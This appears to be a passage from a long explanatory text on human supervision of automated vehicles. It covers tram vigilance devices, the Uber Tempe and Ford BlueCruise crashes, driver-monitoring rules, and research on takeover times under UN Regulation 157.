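The speed check in the last row is the closest tram equivalent of TPWS. At 13 dangerous places in Croydon, beacons now brake any tram that exceeds the limit by more than 5 km/h or 10 percent, whichever is greater. Nobody has to determine whether the driver is awake. The speed check offers the surest protection of all these measures against another Sandilands, but only where somebody has recognised the danger. Before the accident, neither the operator nor the regulator had identified overturning on a curve as a serious risk. Some drivers had braked late and hard at Sandilands but had not told their managers, partly because they feared the consequences.

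The evidence for Guardian comes mainly from the tram operator. The system recorded 382 fatigue events in the 11 months from April 2018 and 167 in the ten months from April 2019, a fall from about 35 a month to 17. Between those periods, the operator used the camera data to redesign drivers' shifts, so the camera may have helped more by showing when drivers were tired than by waking them up. There was no comparison group, and the figures exclude any lapses the camera missed. The operator also reported that no safety incident had followed an alert. According to *Croydon Tramlink* (2026), a page by Guardian's manufacturer, Seeing Machines, the tramway has recently upgraded to the latest version.

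Stewart (2023) reports in a later letter, *RAIB Report*, that the industry's safety board thought the most reliable option was a well-adjusted vigilance device linked to the brakes, with several regular inputs from the driver. The regulator accepted either that or a camera. Among other British tramways, Edinburgh, Blackpool and Birmingham installed vigilance devices, though Birmingham judged several inputs impracticable. Camera monitoring has since become much more common in cars, where drivers have to watch a system that steers for them.

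### When the train drives itself

Many metros go further and let the train accelerate, brake and stop at stations by itself. The driver stays in the cab, usually closes the doors and starts the train, and watches the track. In an American simulator of a high-speed train, partial automation such as cruise control led drivers to watch the view outside more than the instruments and affected how consistently they responded to brake and motor failures. Response times under full automation did not vary in the same way, so the effect did not depend only on the degree of automation.

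Automation plans can also easily overlook some of the driver's work. In *Hidden Roles of the Train Driver*, Karvonen and colleagues (2011) studied the Helsinki metro before a planned move to automatic operation. They found that, besides driving, drivers anticipated trouble on platforms, noticed small faults and kept passengers informed. A driver who only watches may still do these things, but gets less practice at braking a heavy train on wet rails. Regular manual trips can maintain that skill, and Bainbridge recommended similar practice for process operators.

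On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train running automatically hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including its operator. Electrical circuits in the track are supposed to detect every train so that the control system can keep the next one at a distance. One circuit failed to detect the stationary train, so the system sent the following train a full-speed command. The operator applied the emergency brake when the train ahead came into view, but she didn't have enough room to stop, and a more attentive operator would probably have made little difference. The NTSB attributed the accident to the faulty circuit and to the transit agency's failure to test for such faults.

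The agency switched to manual driving across the whole network. This kept operators in practice and gave them more reason to look ahead, but they still relied on the same track circuits for their permitted speeds. While driving manually, they also overran dozens of red signals over the following years. After replacing the suspect circuit equipment, the agency restored automatic operation on the Red Line in December 2024 and on the other lines by mid-2025. Operators remain in the cabs, again supervising a system that rarely fails, so their safety depends heavily on the agency finding a circuit fault before a train reaches it.

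### A thousand false alarms for ten conflicts

Washington's control centre had been receiving thousands of alarms a week about track circuits, most of which needed no urgent response. Controllers routinely acknowledged them and moved on. Even a very accurate alarm can produce this situation if the danger it looks for is rare. Suppose that a system checks 100,000 encounters between aircraft, of which ten are real conflicts. It detects 99 percent of the real conflicts and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the harmless encounters:

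true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. Making the system better at detecting conflicts would hardly change this, because it already finds nearly all of them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. A designer can also raise the threshold for an alarm. If this cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent and the hit rate to 90 percent, there would be 9 true alarms and 100 false ones. The operator would hear far fewer false alarms, but the system would miss about one more conflict.

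Many people expect operators who hear mostly false alarms to respond slowly or not at all to real ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in real operations, using 495 alerts that warned controllers at American en-route centres that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28 to 58 percent.

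Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that any of these alerts were for real conflicts. The controllers did not respond more slowly either, and they had often already told an aircraft to change course before the alert sounded. They were watching the radar themselves, so they could recognise a false alert and ignore it safely. Not responding to an alarm is therefore poor evidence of complacency unless we also know whether the alarm was real.

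This is better evidence about experienced operators than a laboratory study with students, but it covers a narrow range. About half the alerts were real, so the result does not show that controllers would cope equally well if only one in 100 were real, as in the example above. The result also depends on the controller being able to check the alarm against an independent view. A controller at Washington's metro had no comparable way to see whether a track circuit was failing to detect a train. The AWS horn presents a different problem, since a horn for a yellow signal is correct but often calls for no immediate action.

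Warnings can be made more informative by giving them only when the driver does not seem to be responding. *ORBIT*, a Dutch system, warns a driver who is approaching a red signal too fast. *To Beep or Not to Beep* describes tests with 17 drivers in a simulator and four weeks of service on one route. Drivers accepted ORBIT and preferred a spoken warning to a tone. They wanted warnings to be rare and to come just early enough to act on, and the designers had to adjust the system to avoid unnecessary ones. ORBIT relies on satellite positioning and a mobile network, either of which can fail, so drivers cannot treat the absence of a warning as proof that it is safe to continue. Four weeks were too short to show whether they would start to treat it that way.

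## The Uber crash in Tempe and the monitoring of drivers in partly automated cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car had nothing like a tram's vigilance device, which would at least have required her to respond from time to time. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

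### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Its software sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated objects of unknown class as stationary. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as this woman was.

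| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The class switches between "vehicle" and "other"; the predicted path is either none at all or straight along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The class changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The class changes back to "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
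| 1.2 | The class changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian more than four seconds before the software recognised an emergency. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it restarted the tracking and treated her as a new object with no known movement, although she was walking steadily across the road.

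Uber added the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited a second to check the danger or let the operator act, but it did not alert her during that second. At 43 mph the car covered about 19 metres in that time. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the hold, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

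Volvo's own emergency braking was off, because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, using 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors. But a British research centre got a similar result on a test track, using a dummy with a bicycle, so an ordinary Volvo would probably have protected the woman better than Uber's experimental one.

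### A camera that nobody checked

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down to where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last look down began about six seconds before the impact, and she looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver coming out of the preceding bend could have seen the woman 3.9 seconds before impact and stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. An operator could therefore have taken over as Uber expected, but only if she was already watching the road.

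The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. Watching a show is more deliberate than failing to check a gauge in a laboratory experiment, but her experience had given her little reason to look up. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and earlier that evening she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

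Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat ready to take over while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for the notes and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Skitka's experiment with pairs suggests that a colleague would not necessarily have spotted the pedestrian, but with one in the next seat, the driver would have found it much harder to watch television on her phone unnoticed.

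The camera could have revealed the problem, but managers seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew that its operators sometimes stopped watching, although the 18 cases do not show how common phone use was, because most checks followed a complaint. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

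When testing resumed nine months later, Uber put the second person back in the car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second hold. It limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

### Tesla: warnings, a recall and a verdict

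Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training and an employer that could supervise them, whereas people who buy a partly automated car get an owner's manual. These cars are level 2 on the SAE scale, which means their drivers must watch the road throughout. A few other models let drivers look away until the car asks them to resume driving.

The best-known system of this kind is Tesla's Autopilot. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In 2018 another Tesla driver died when Autopilot steered his car into a highway barrier at Mountain View, California, while he was playing a game on his phone. In each of its investigations of partly automated cars, the NTSB listed driver inattention stemming from overreliance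 on the automation among the probable causes. In 2017 it asked six manufacturers to find better ways of checking that drivers were engaged, and to stop their systems from working on roads the systems were not designed for.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States and, unlike the NTSB, can demand recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the country, after NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

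Four months later NHTSA closed its original investigation, which had found at least 13 fatal crashes where foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part. It also opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update were still crashing, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The update might still have reduced the number of crashes, but a safeguard that drivers can switch off is least likely to protect those who most need it.

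In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver had misused Autopilot. The driver had dropped his phone near Key Largo in 2019 and bent down to look for it. His Tesla drove through a T-junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, because he was not looking and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict gives manufacturers a financial reason to prevent misuse they can foresee, although a verdict on one crash is weak evidence about the system's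 safety.

### Steering torque and gaze cameras

Most cars monitor the driver with either a torque sensor or a gaze camera. A torque sensor in the steering column measures the turning force of the driver's hands. It is a poor guide to attention, because a driver may hold the wheel too lightly to register, and a weight hung on the wheel can produce the same reading as a hand. It also doesn't measure where the driver is looking. A gaze camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, so it can work while the hands are off the wheel.

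If the driver fails either check, the car usually shows a message, then adds a sound and perhaps a vibration, and finally slows down. Some systems also lock the driver out, so that they can't be switched on again for the rest of the trip or longer. Lockout penalizes repeated inattention, whereas a driver can silence a simple warning with a brief touch or glance and then stop paying attention again.

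Ford's BlueCruise tracks the driver's gaze with a camera and allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways. In early 2024, two Fords in this mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines what the camera system detected.

In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was apparently following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a glance of 0.2 seconds at the road restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the screen for four seconds in total, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each one he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively, and the system classed him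 as attentive.

In Philadelphia, the camera system classified the driver as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a test driver sit in the same position and look at a phone held there, the system classified him as looking at the windshield, because the camera was on the steering column and its view did not include the space between the wheel and the glass. The driver was also impaired by alcohol and driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, so a better camera might not have prevented the crash.

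The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, sets stricter conditions for its top scores:

| What the system checks | BlueCruise in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warns after 5 seconds | Warns after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Counts up to 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
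| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Can pass for the road | Must detect it |

A stricter count would have treated the San Antonio driver's short glances as one long distraction. But another warning might not have saved anyone. He had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and looked away again after each one.

The drivers mattered in these crashes because the cars were unlikely to stop by themselves. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control did not slow for a vehicle unless its sensors had detected it moving. Ford had chosen this limit to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges, much as Uber had restricted its cars' automatic braking. Ford's separate emergency braking did not activate either, and the company did not expect it to in such conditions. The owner's manual warned in general terms that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but did not mention the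 65 mph limit.

The NTSB asked Ford to make its driver monitoring add up short distractions and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It called for tighter limits on speeding, since Ford's speed-limit feature was optional and could be set to allow 20 mph over the limit. NHTSA's defects office has opened its own investigation, according to WardsAuto.

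### What reminders change

Drivers may become more distracted as they get used to partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, lent cars to volunteers for four weeks. By the end, those driving a Volvo that steered itself were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. The study was small, but it shows complacency developing over weeks of ordinary driving rather than in a two-hour laboratory session. A later study cited by the NTSB compared two systems from the same manufacturer and found that drivers did more unrelated tasks with the newer one, which could steer for longer without interruption.

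In another IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. They received a first warning to put their hands on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, and usually responded within a few seconds. Fewer warnings escalated to the next stage over the month, so the drivers had learned to respond. But they did not become more attentive between warnings, and some seem to have fitted other activities around the warnings. Train drivers who cancelled the AWS horn by habit behaved similarly. A reminder trains people to do whatever stops it, so it works best if that action is close to the one that keeps them safe. A reminder that stops when the driver looks at the road for two seconds should therefore work better than one that stops when the driver nudges the wheel.

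Even a driver who is watching the road may not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues, reports a test-track study of 106 drivers. The car drove itself very reliably behind another car for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the way, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told some of them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

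The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. In Endsley's terms, they had perceived it but did not understand in time that they had to act. No gaze camera or torque sensor can detect that mistake. The 28 percent figure probably overstates how many drivers would hit a real car on a real road, because some may reasonably decide to drive over a bag, and people on a test track may trust the experimenters to keep them safe. The result is still strong evidence that checking drivers' eyes and hands is not enough.

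A driver's expectations also depend on the product. IIHS surveyed owners of three manufacturers' systems, all of which required constant supervision. The share who were comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent, depending on the system. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more unrelated things while driving.

### Rules for driver monitoring

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets common requirements for these systems. It applies in Europe, Japan and other places that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a UN agreement, but not in the United States. The system must check that the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and stop the car if the driver still does not respond. A driver who repeatedly fails to respond temporarily loses access to the system. Manufacturers must not suggest that the system can do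 more than it can, and they must report safety problems that occur in use.

The first version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Amendments in 2025 allowed hands-free driving on motorways and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, such as overtaking a slower vehicle. Checking the driver's gaze becomes more important in hands-free driving, because the car can no longer learn anything from the driver's hands. The regulation permits more automation provided that the car monitors its driver, but the track experiment suggests that monitoring cannot guarantee a timely response.

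The European Union also requires cars to warn distracted drivers, whether or not they are using automation. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require effective driver monitoring in every new car capable of partial automation, replacing a similar recommendation from 2020.

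### Steering together

Another approach is to give the driver something to do all the time. In haptic shared control, driver and machine steer together, and each feels the force the other applies to the wheel. In its simplest form the machine acts like a spring:

guidance torque = stiffness × (steering angle the machine aims for − actual steering angle)

Suppose the stiffness is 0.2 newton-metres per degree and the machine's target angle is 10 degrees to the left of the current one. The driver then feels a pull of 2 newton-metres to the left, and can follow it or resist it with moderate effort. With zero stiffness the driver steers alone, and with very high stiffness the machine does. At intermediate stiffness, the driver keeps practising and notices any conflict with the machine at once, whereas the crew of a 737 MAX or the driver of a conventional lane-centring car may discover it late.

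Some existing cars come close to this by yielding easily to the driver's steering. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that these cars stay in the middle of the lane less precisely but their drivers stay more engaged. The slight wandering reminds drivers that the system is imperfect. This works only if drivers hold the wheel, so it conflicts with the hands-free driving that manufacturers want to sell.

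Shared control can also make drivers dependent on it. In a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, continuous guidance helped people keep to their lane, but they steered worse when it suddenly stopped before a bend. Guidance that acted only when the car strayed too far from the middle of the lane did not have this effect.

Researchers at Delft have also tried reversing the roles, so that the person drives and the automation helps only when an eye tracker detects distraction. De Winter describes a simulator study in which 91 people either supervised automation or drove with this backup. The car gave no signal when the backup was active, because drivers who do not know when they have help should be less tempted to rely on it. As with the ground-collision system in F-16 fighters, the machine monitors the person, which it can do without fatigue. Over months of driving, however,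 people might notice that the car always intervenes when they look at their phones, and come to rely on it.

### Safety claims without comparable miles

Manufacturers argue that partial automation is safer than ordinary driving, even when drivers supervise it imperfectly. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported about one crash for every 6.4 million miles driven with its automation on, compared with a national average of one every 700,000 miles. If these figures were comparable, the safety benefit would far outweigh the harm from the lapses described above.

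Tesla's crash rate with the automation on is not comparable with the rate for manual driving or the national rate, because people use the automation mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer. Suppose a car crashes once every 3 million miles on highways and once every 600,000 miles in town, whether or not the automation is on. If drivers use the automation only on highways, it will have one crash every 3 million miles. If a fifth of their remaining driving is on highways and the rest is in town, manual driving will have one crash about every 714,000 miles. The automation then looks about four times as safe, although it has prevented no crashes. Tesla's cars are also newer than the average car, and its figures count mainly crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar restraints, while the national figure includes many milder ones.

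A fair comparison would use the same kind of car on the same roads, with and without the automation. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared crash and insurance records for cars from two manufacturers and found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Emergency braking, which many of the same cars have, has a clear benefit. The researchers often could not tell whether the automation was on at the time of a crash, so they may have missed a benefit or a harm.

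Federal crash reports do not fill the gap. Manufacturers must report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, but they can only report the ones they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum. The NTSB found 35 reported Ford incidents in NHTSA's data for July 2021 to December 2025. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will report more crashes than one that relies on complaints, even if its cars are safer.

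In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report both crashes and miles driven with these systems on. NHTSA never did, and in March 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendation, judging NHTSA's handling of it unacceptable. The NTSB replaced it with a request that new cars record when the automation is on, whether it has issued warnings and whether it has a fault. Those records would help investigators explain individual crashes, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven without a crash.

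## Taking back control from a car that drives itself

Partly automated cars require drivers to keep watching the road even though they have almost nothing to do. Conditional automation, level 3 on the SAE scale, drops that requirement. The car drives itself in set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may read email or watch a film. But the driver must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request, a signal that it is reaching the limit of what it can handle.

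A person who has been reading while the car drives itself needs time before they can drive safely, so the car has to predict early enough that it will reach a situation it cannot handle. It also has to detect every such situation, because a driver who is reading will not notice one that the car has missed.

### From the alert to the first action

After the alert, the driver looks up at the road, moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, works out what is happening, decides what to do and does it. These steps overlap, and the driver's hands can reach the wheel before the driver understands what is happening. Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from the alert to the first deliberate braking or steering.

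*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports an early experiment with 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while the participants did a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane, and a tone sounded. Half of the participants were then five seconds from the crash, and the other half were seven. A separate group drove the same route by hand and heard no tone.

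| Average (standard deviation in brackets) | Five seconds' notice | Seven seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Strongest acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² (3.3) | 5.7 m/s² (3.9) |
| Strongest acceleration, when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² (1.5) | 1.8 m/s² (0.5) |

Participants with less notice acted more than a second sooner, but Gold's team concluded that they acted worse. They braked more and checked their mirrors less, and three of them stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily. In both groups, only a few of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The researchers had kept the middle lane empty, so not looking caused no collisions.

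The difference in acceleration between five and seven seconds' notice was not statistically significant. The difference between automated and manual driving was much larger, although the comparison group had only 13 usable participants. People who had been driving all along manoeuvred more gently with five seconds' notice than distracted people did with seven.

### Why a quick response can be a bad one

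Gold and Klaus Bengler reported in 2014 that, with warnings of five and seven seconds, drivers looked at the road within a second and touched the wheel within two. Touching the wheel within two seconds does not mean they were ready to drive by then. A driver who grabs the wheel and swerves into a motorcyclist has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly two seconds later.

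Drivers take over faster in urgent situations, so a fast average may only mean that the experimenters gave them little time to respond. Averages can also hide failures, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to include. Better measures of takeover quality include how close the car came to a collision, how hard the driver braked or steered, and whether they checked the lane they moved into.

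Drivers tend to take longer to resume control when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when prompted, as they might before a motorway exit. Drivers who had only been monitoring the car took a median of about 4.5 seconds, but individual times ranged from about two seconds to nearly 26. Reading made drivers slower and their times more varied. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that the median delay is 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it.

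Most of these drivers could presumably have reacted faster. They took their time because nothing forced them to hurry, as a careful driver should. But a car designed around the average driver would hand over control, or stop waiting, while many slower drivers were still getting ready.

### What lengthens a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest summary of this research, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures how much the averages differed between experimental conditions, not how much individual drivers differ.

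Comparisons within the same experiment give a better idea of what causes delay:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or tablet | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and unoccupied* | 1.19 s longer |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 s longer |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s shorter |
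| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | 1.41 s shorter |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that drivers should not use handheld devices if they might have to take over urgently. Mounting the screen on the dashboard would remove most of the delay, and the car could also switch off a built-in screen when the driver needs to take over. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

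The effect of practice is a reason to doubt the overall average. In 92 of the 129 studies, participants went through more than one condition, so many had already taken over at least once that day. An owner might get their first urgent request to take over after months of uneventful journeys. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone.

Accidents depend on the slowest drivers, and the average response time is a poor guide to how long they take. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 cars each issue 50 takeover requests a year and drivers answer 99.9 percent of them in time. Drivers would still fail to answer 5,000 requests in time each year. This is why a driver who has fallen asleep matters more to the design than one who takes three seconds instead of two. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe amount of notice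 from their data.

### The ten-second rule

International rules for level 3 cars allow for drivers who are slow to take back control by requiring the car to keep driving while it waits. The main text is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane-keeping systems. It covers motorway-type roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The first version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

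A takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Any film playing on the car's own display stops at once. If the driver has not responded within four seconds, the car must escalate the warning and add something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a tug of the brakes. The car may slow down in the meantime, but it must keep steering and avoiding other traffic.

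If the driver still does not respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop with its hazard lights flashing. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre. During those ten seconds, the driver can end the automation by steering or braking with their hands on the wheel. Just holding the wheel is enough only if the car also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Checking for attention is a better test than checking only for a touch on the wheel, but the track experiment by Victor and colleagues showed that a driver can look straight at an obstacle without realising that they have to act.

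The ten-second minimum has exceptions and limits:

- After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately.
- Before an event it knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit, it must ask early enough to be able to stop before reaching it if nobody responds.
- If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself without waiting for anyone.

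After asking the driver to take over, the car must therefore wait ten seconds before it starts to stop, but the danger may be less than ten seconds away. When something unexpected happens, the car has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which could be a fallen load three seconds ahead.

Drivers may look away, but they may not sleep or climb into the back. The car issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It also checks for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it doesn't find them for 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and it then has up to 15 seconds to issue a takeover request. A driver who nods off could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the request comes and another ten before the car begins to stop, which is acceptable only because the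 car can drive itself for that long.

The regulation also guards against mode confusion. When the driver takes over, the car must not switch to a lesser form of automation that still steers or controls the speed. Otherwise the driver might think they had only confirmed that they were awake, or that the car was still monitoring the road for them.

### How far a car travels while it waits

The distance covered in ten seconds is the speed multiplied by ten. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, a car travels about 167 m, and at 130 km/h about 361 m. If nobody responds, the braking distance comes on top:

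braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The regulation generally limits braking in a minimal risk manoeuvre to 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. With constant braking at that rate, the distances are:

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | about 350 m |
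| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m |

These distances are no problem for a motorway exit, which is on the car's map, but the car has to detect a stopped lorry with its sensors. To give the driver ten seconds at 130 km/h, it would have to detect the lorry from 361 m away, and the driver would then still need room to brake or change lanes. A car that brakes by itself needs to detect the lorry from only 163 m, so sensors will have enough range for the car to stop long before they have enough to give a distracted driver a comfortable handover.

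### A fallback that needs no driver

The distances support designing the car so that it can always reach a safe state by itself, with the driver's help as a bonus. The unanswered requests also support this design, since no alarm can wake every driver or revive one who has had a stroke. So do Bainbridge's advice on failures that unfold within seconds and the sudden handover on Air France 447.

The objection to stopping in lane is that a stopped car on a motorway is a hazard. Drivers behind do not expect it, and the occupants may get out into fast traffic. Some partly automated cars, like the Fords in the 2024 crashes, may also fail to brake for a stationary vehicle when travelling at motorway speed. Stopping in lane is easier to justify in a slow-moving traffic jam than on an open road at night.

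The rules partly answer this objection. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the minimal risk manoeuvre, and the car must head for the least risky stopping place, such as the hard shoulder. But the car may still have to stop in its own lane if the motorway has no hard shoulder, if heavy traffic blocks the way to it, or if the fault that triggered the manoeuvre has disabled the sensors needed for a lane change.

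Even so, relying on a driver who has not responded for ten seconds is unlikely to be safer than stopping. The objection is a stronger argument for making such stops rare and giving the car a better place to stop. Frequent stops would endanger other people, and drivers who knew the car would always stop might respond more slowly. The regulation slightly discourages such delays by keeping the system off after a minimal risk manoeuvre until the driver restarts the engine.

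A car that could reliably reach a safe place without help would meet the definition of level 4 on the roads where it could do so. As this fallback improves, there is less reason to interrupt the driver.

### Carmakers retreat from level 3

By late 2026 the two German carmakers that pioneered level 3 in Europe had dropped it from their new flagship models. Mercedes left its Drive Pilot system out of the updated S-Class at the start of the year. According to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, the system had cost $2,500 a year in the United States and worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. In Germany it worked at up to 95 km/h. Mercedes said it expected to offer a more useful system within two or three years.

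BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3, which worked at up to 60 km/h, in 2024 and dropped it from the 7 Series with the 2026 update. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company blamed weak demand but is continuing development. The price may explain some of the weak demand. TechRider.ro's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă* gives it as €6,000, compared with €1,450 for a hands-free system that works at up to 130 km/h but requires the driver to watch the road. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Fiat, shelved a level 3 system before selling any, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

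In December 2025 China approved level 3 car models from Changan and BAIC for trials by designated operators on set roads, but not for sale to private buyers.

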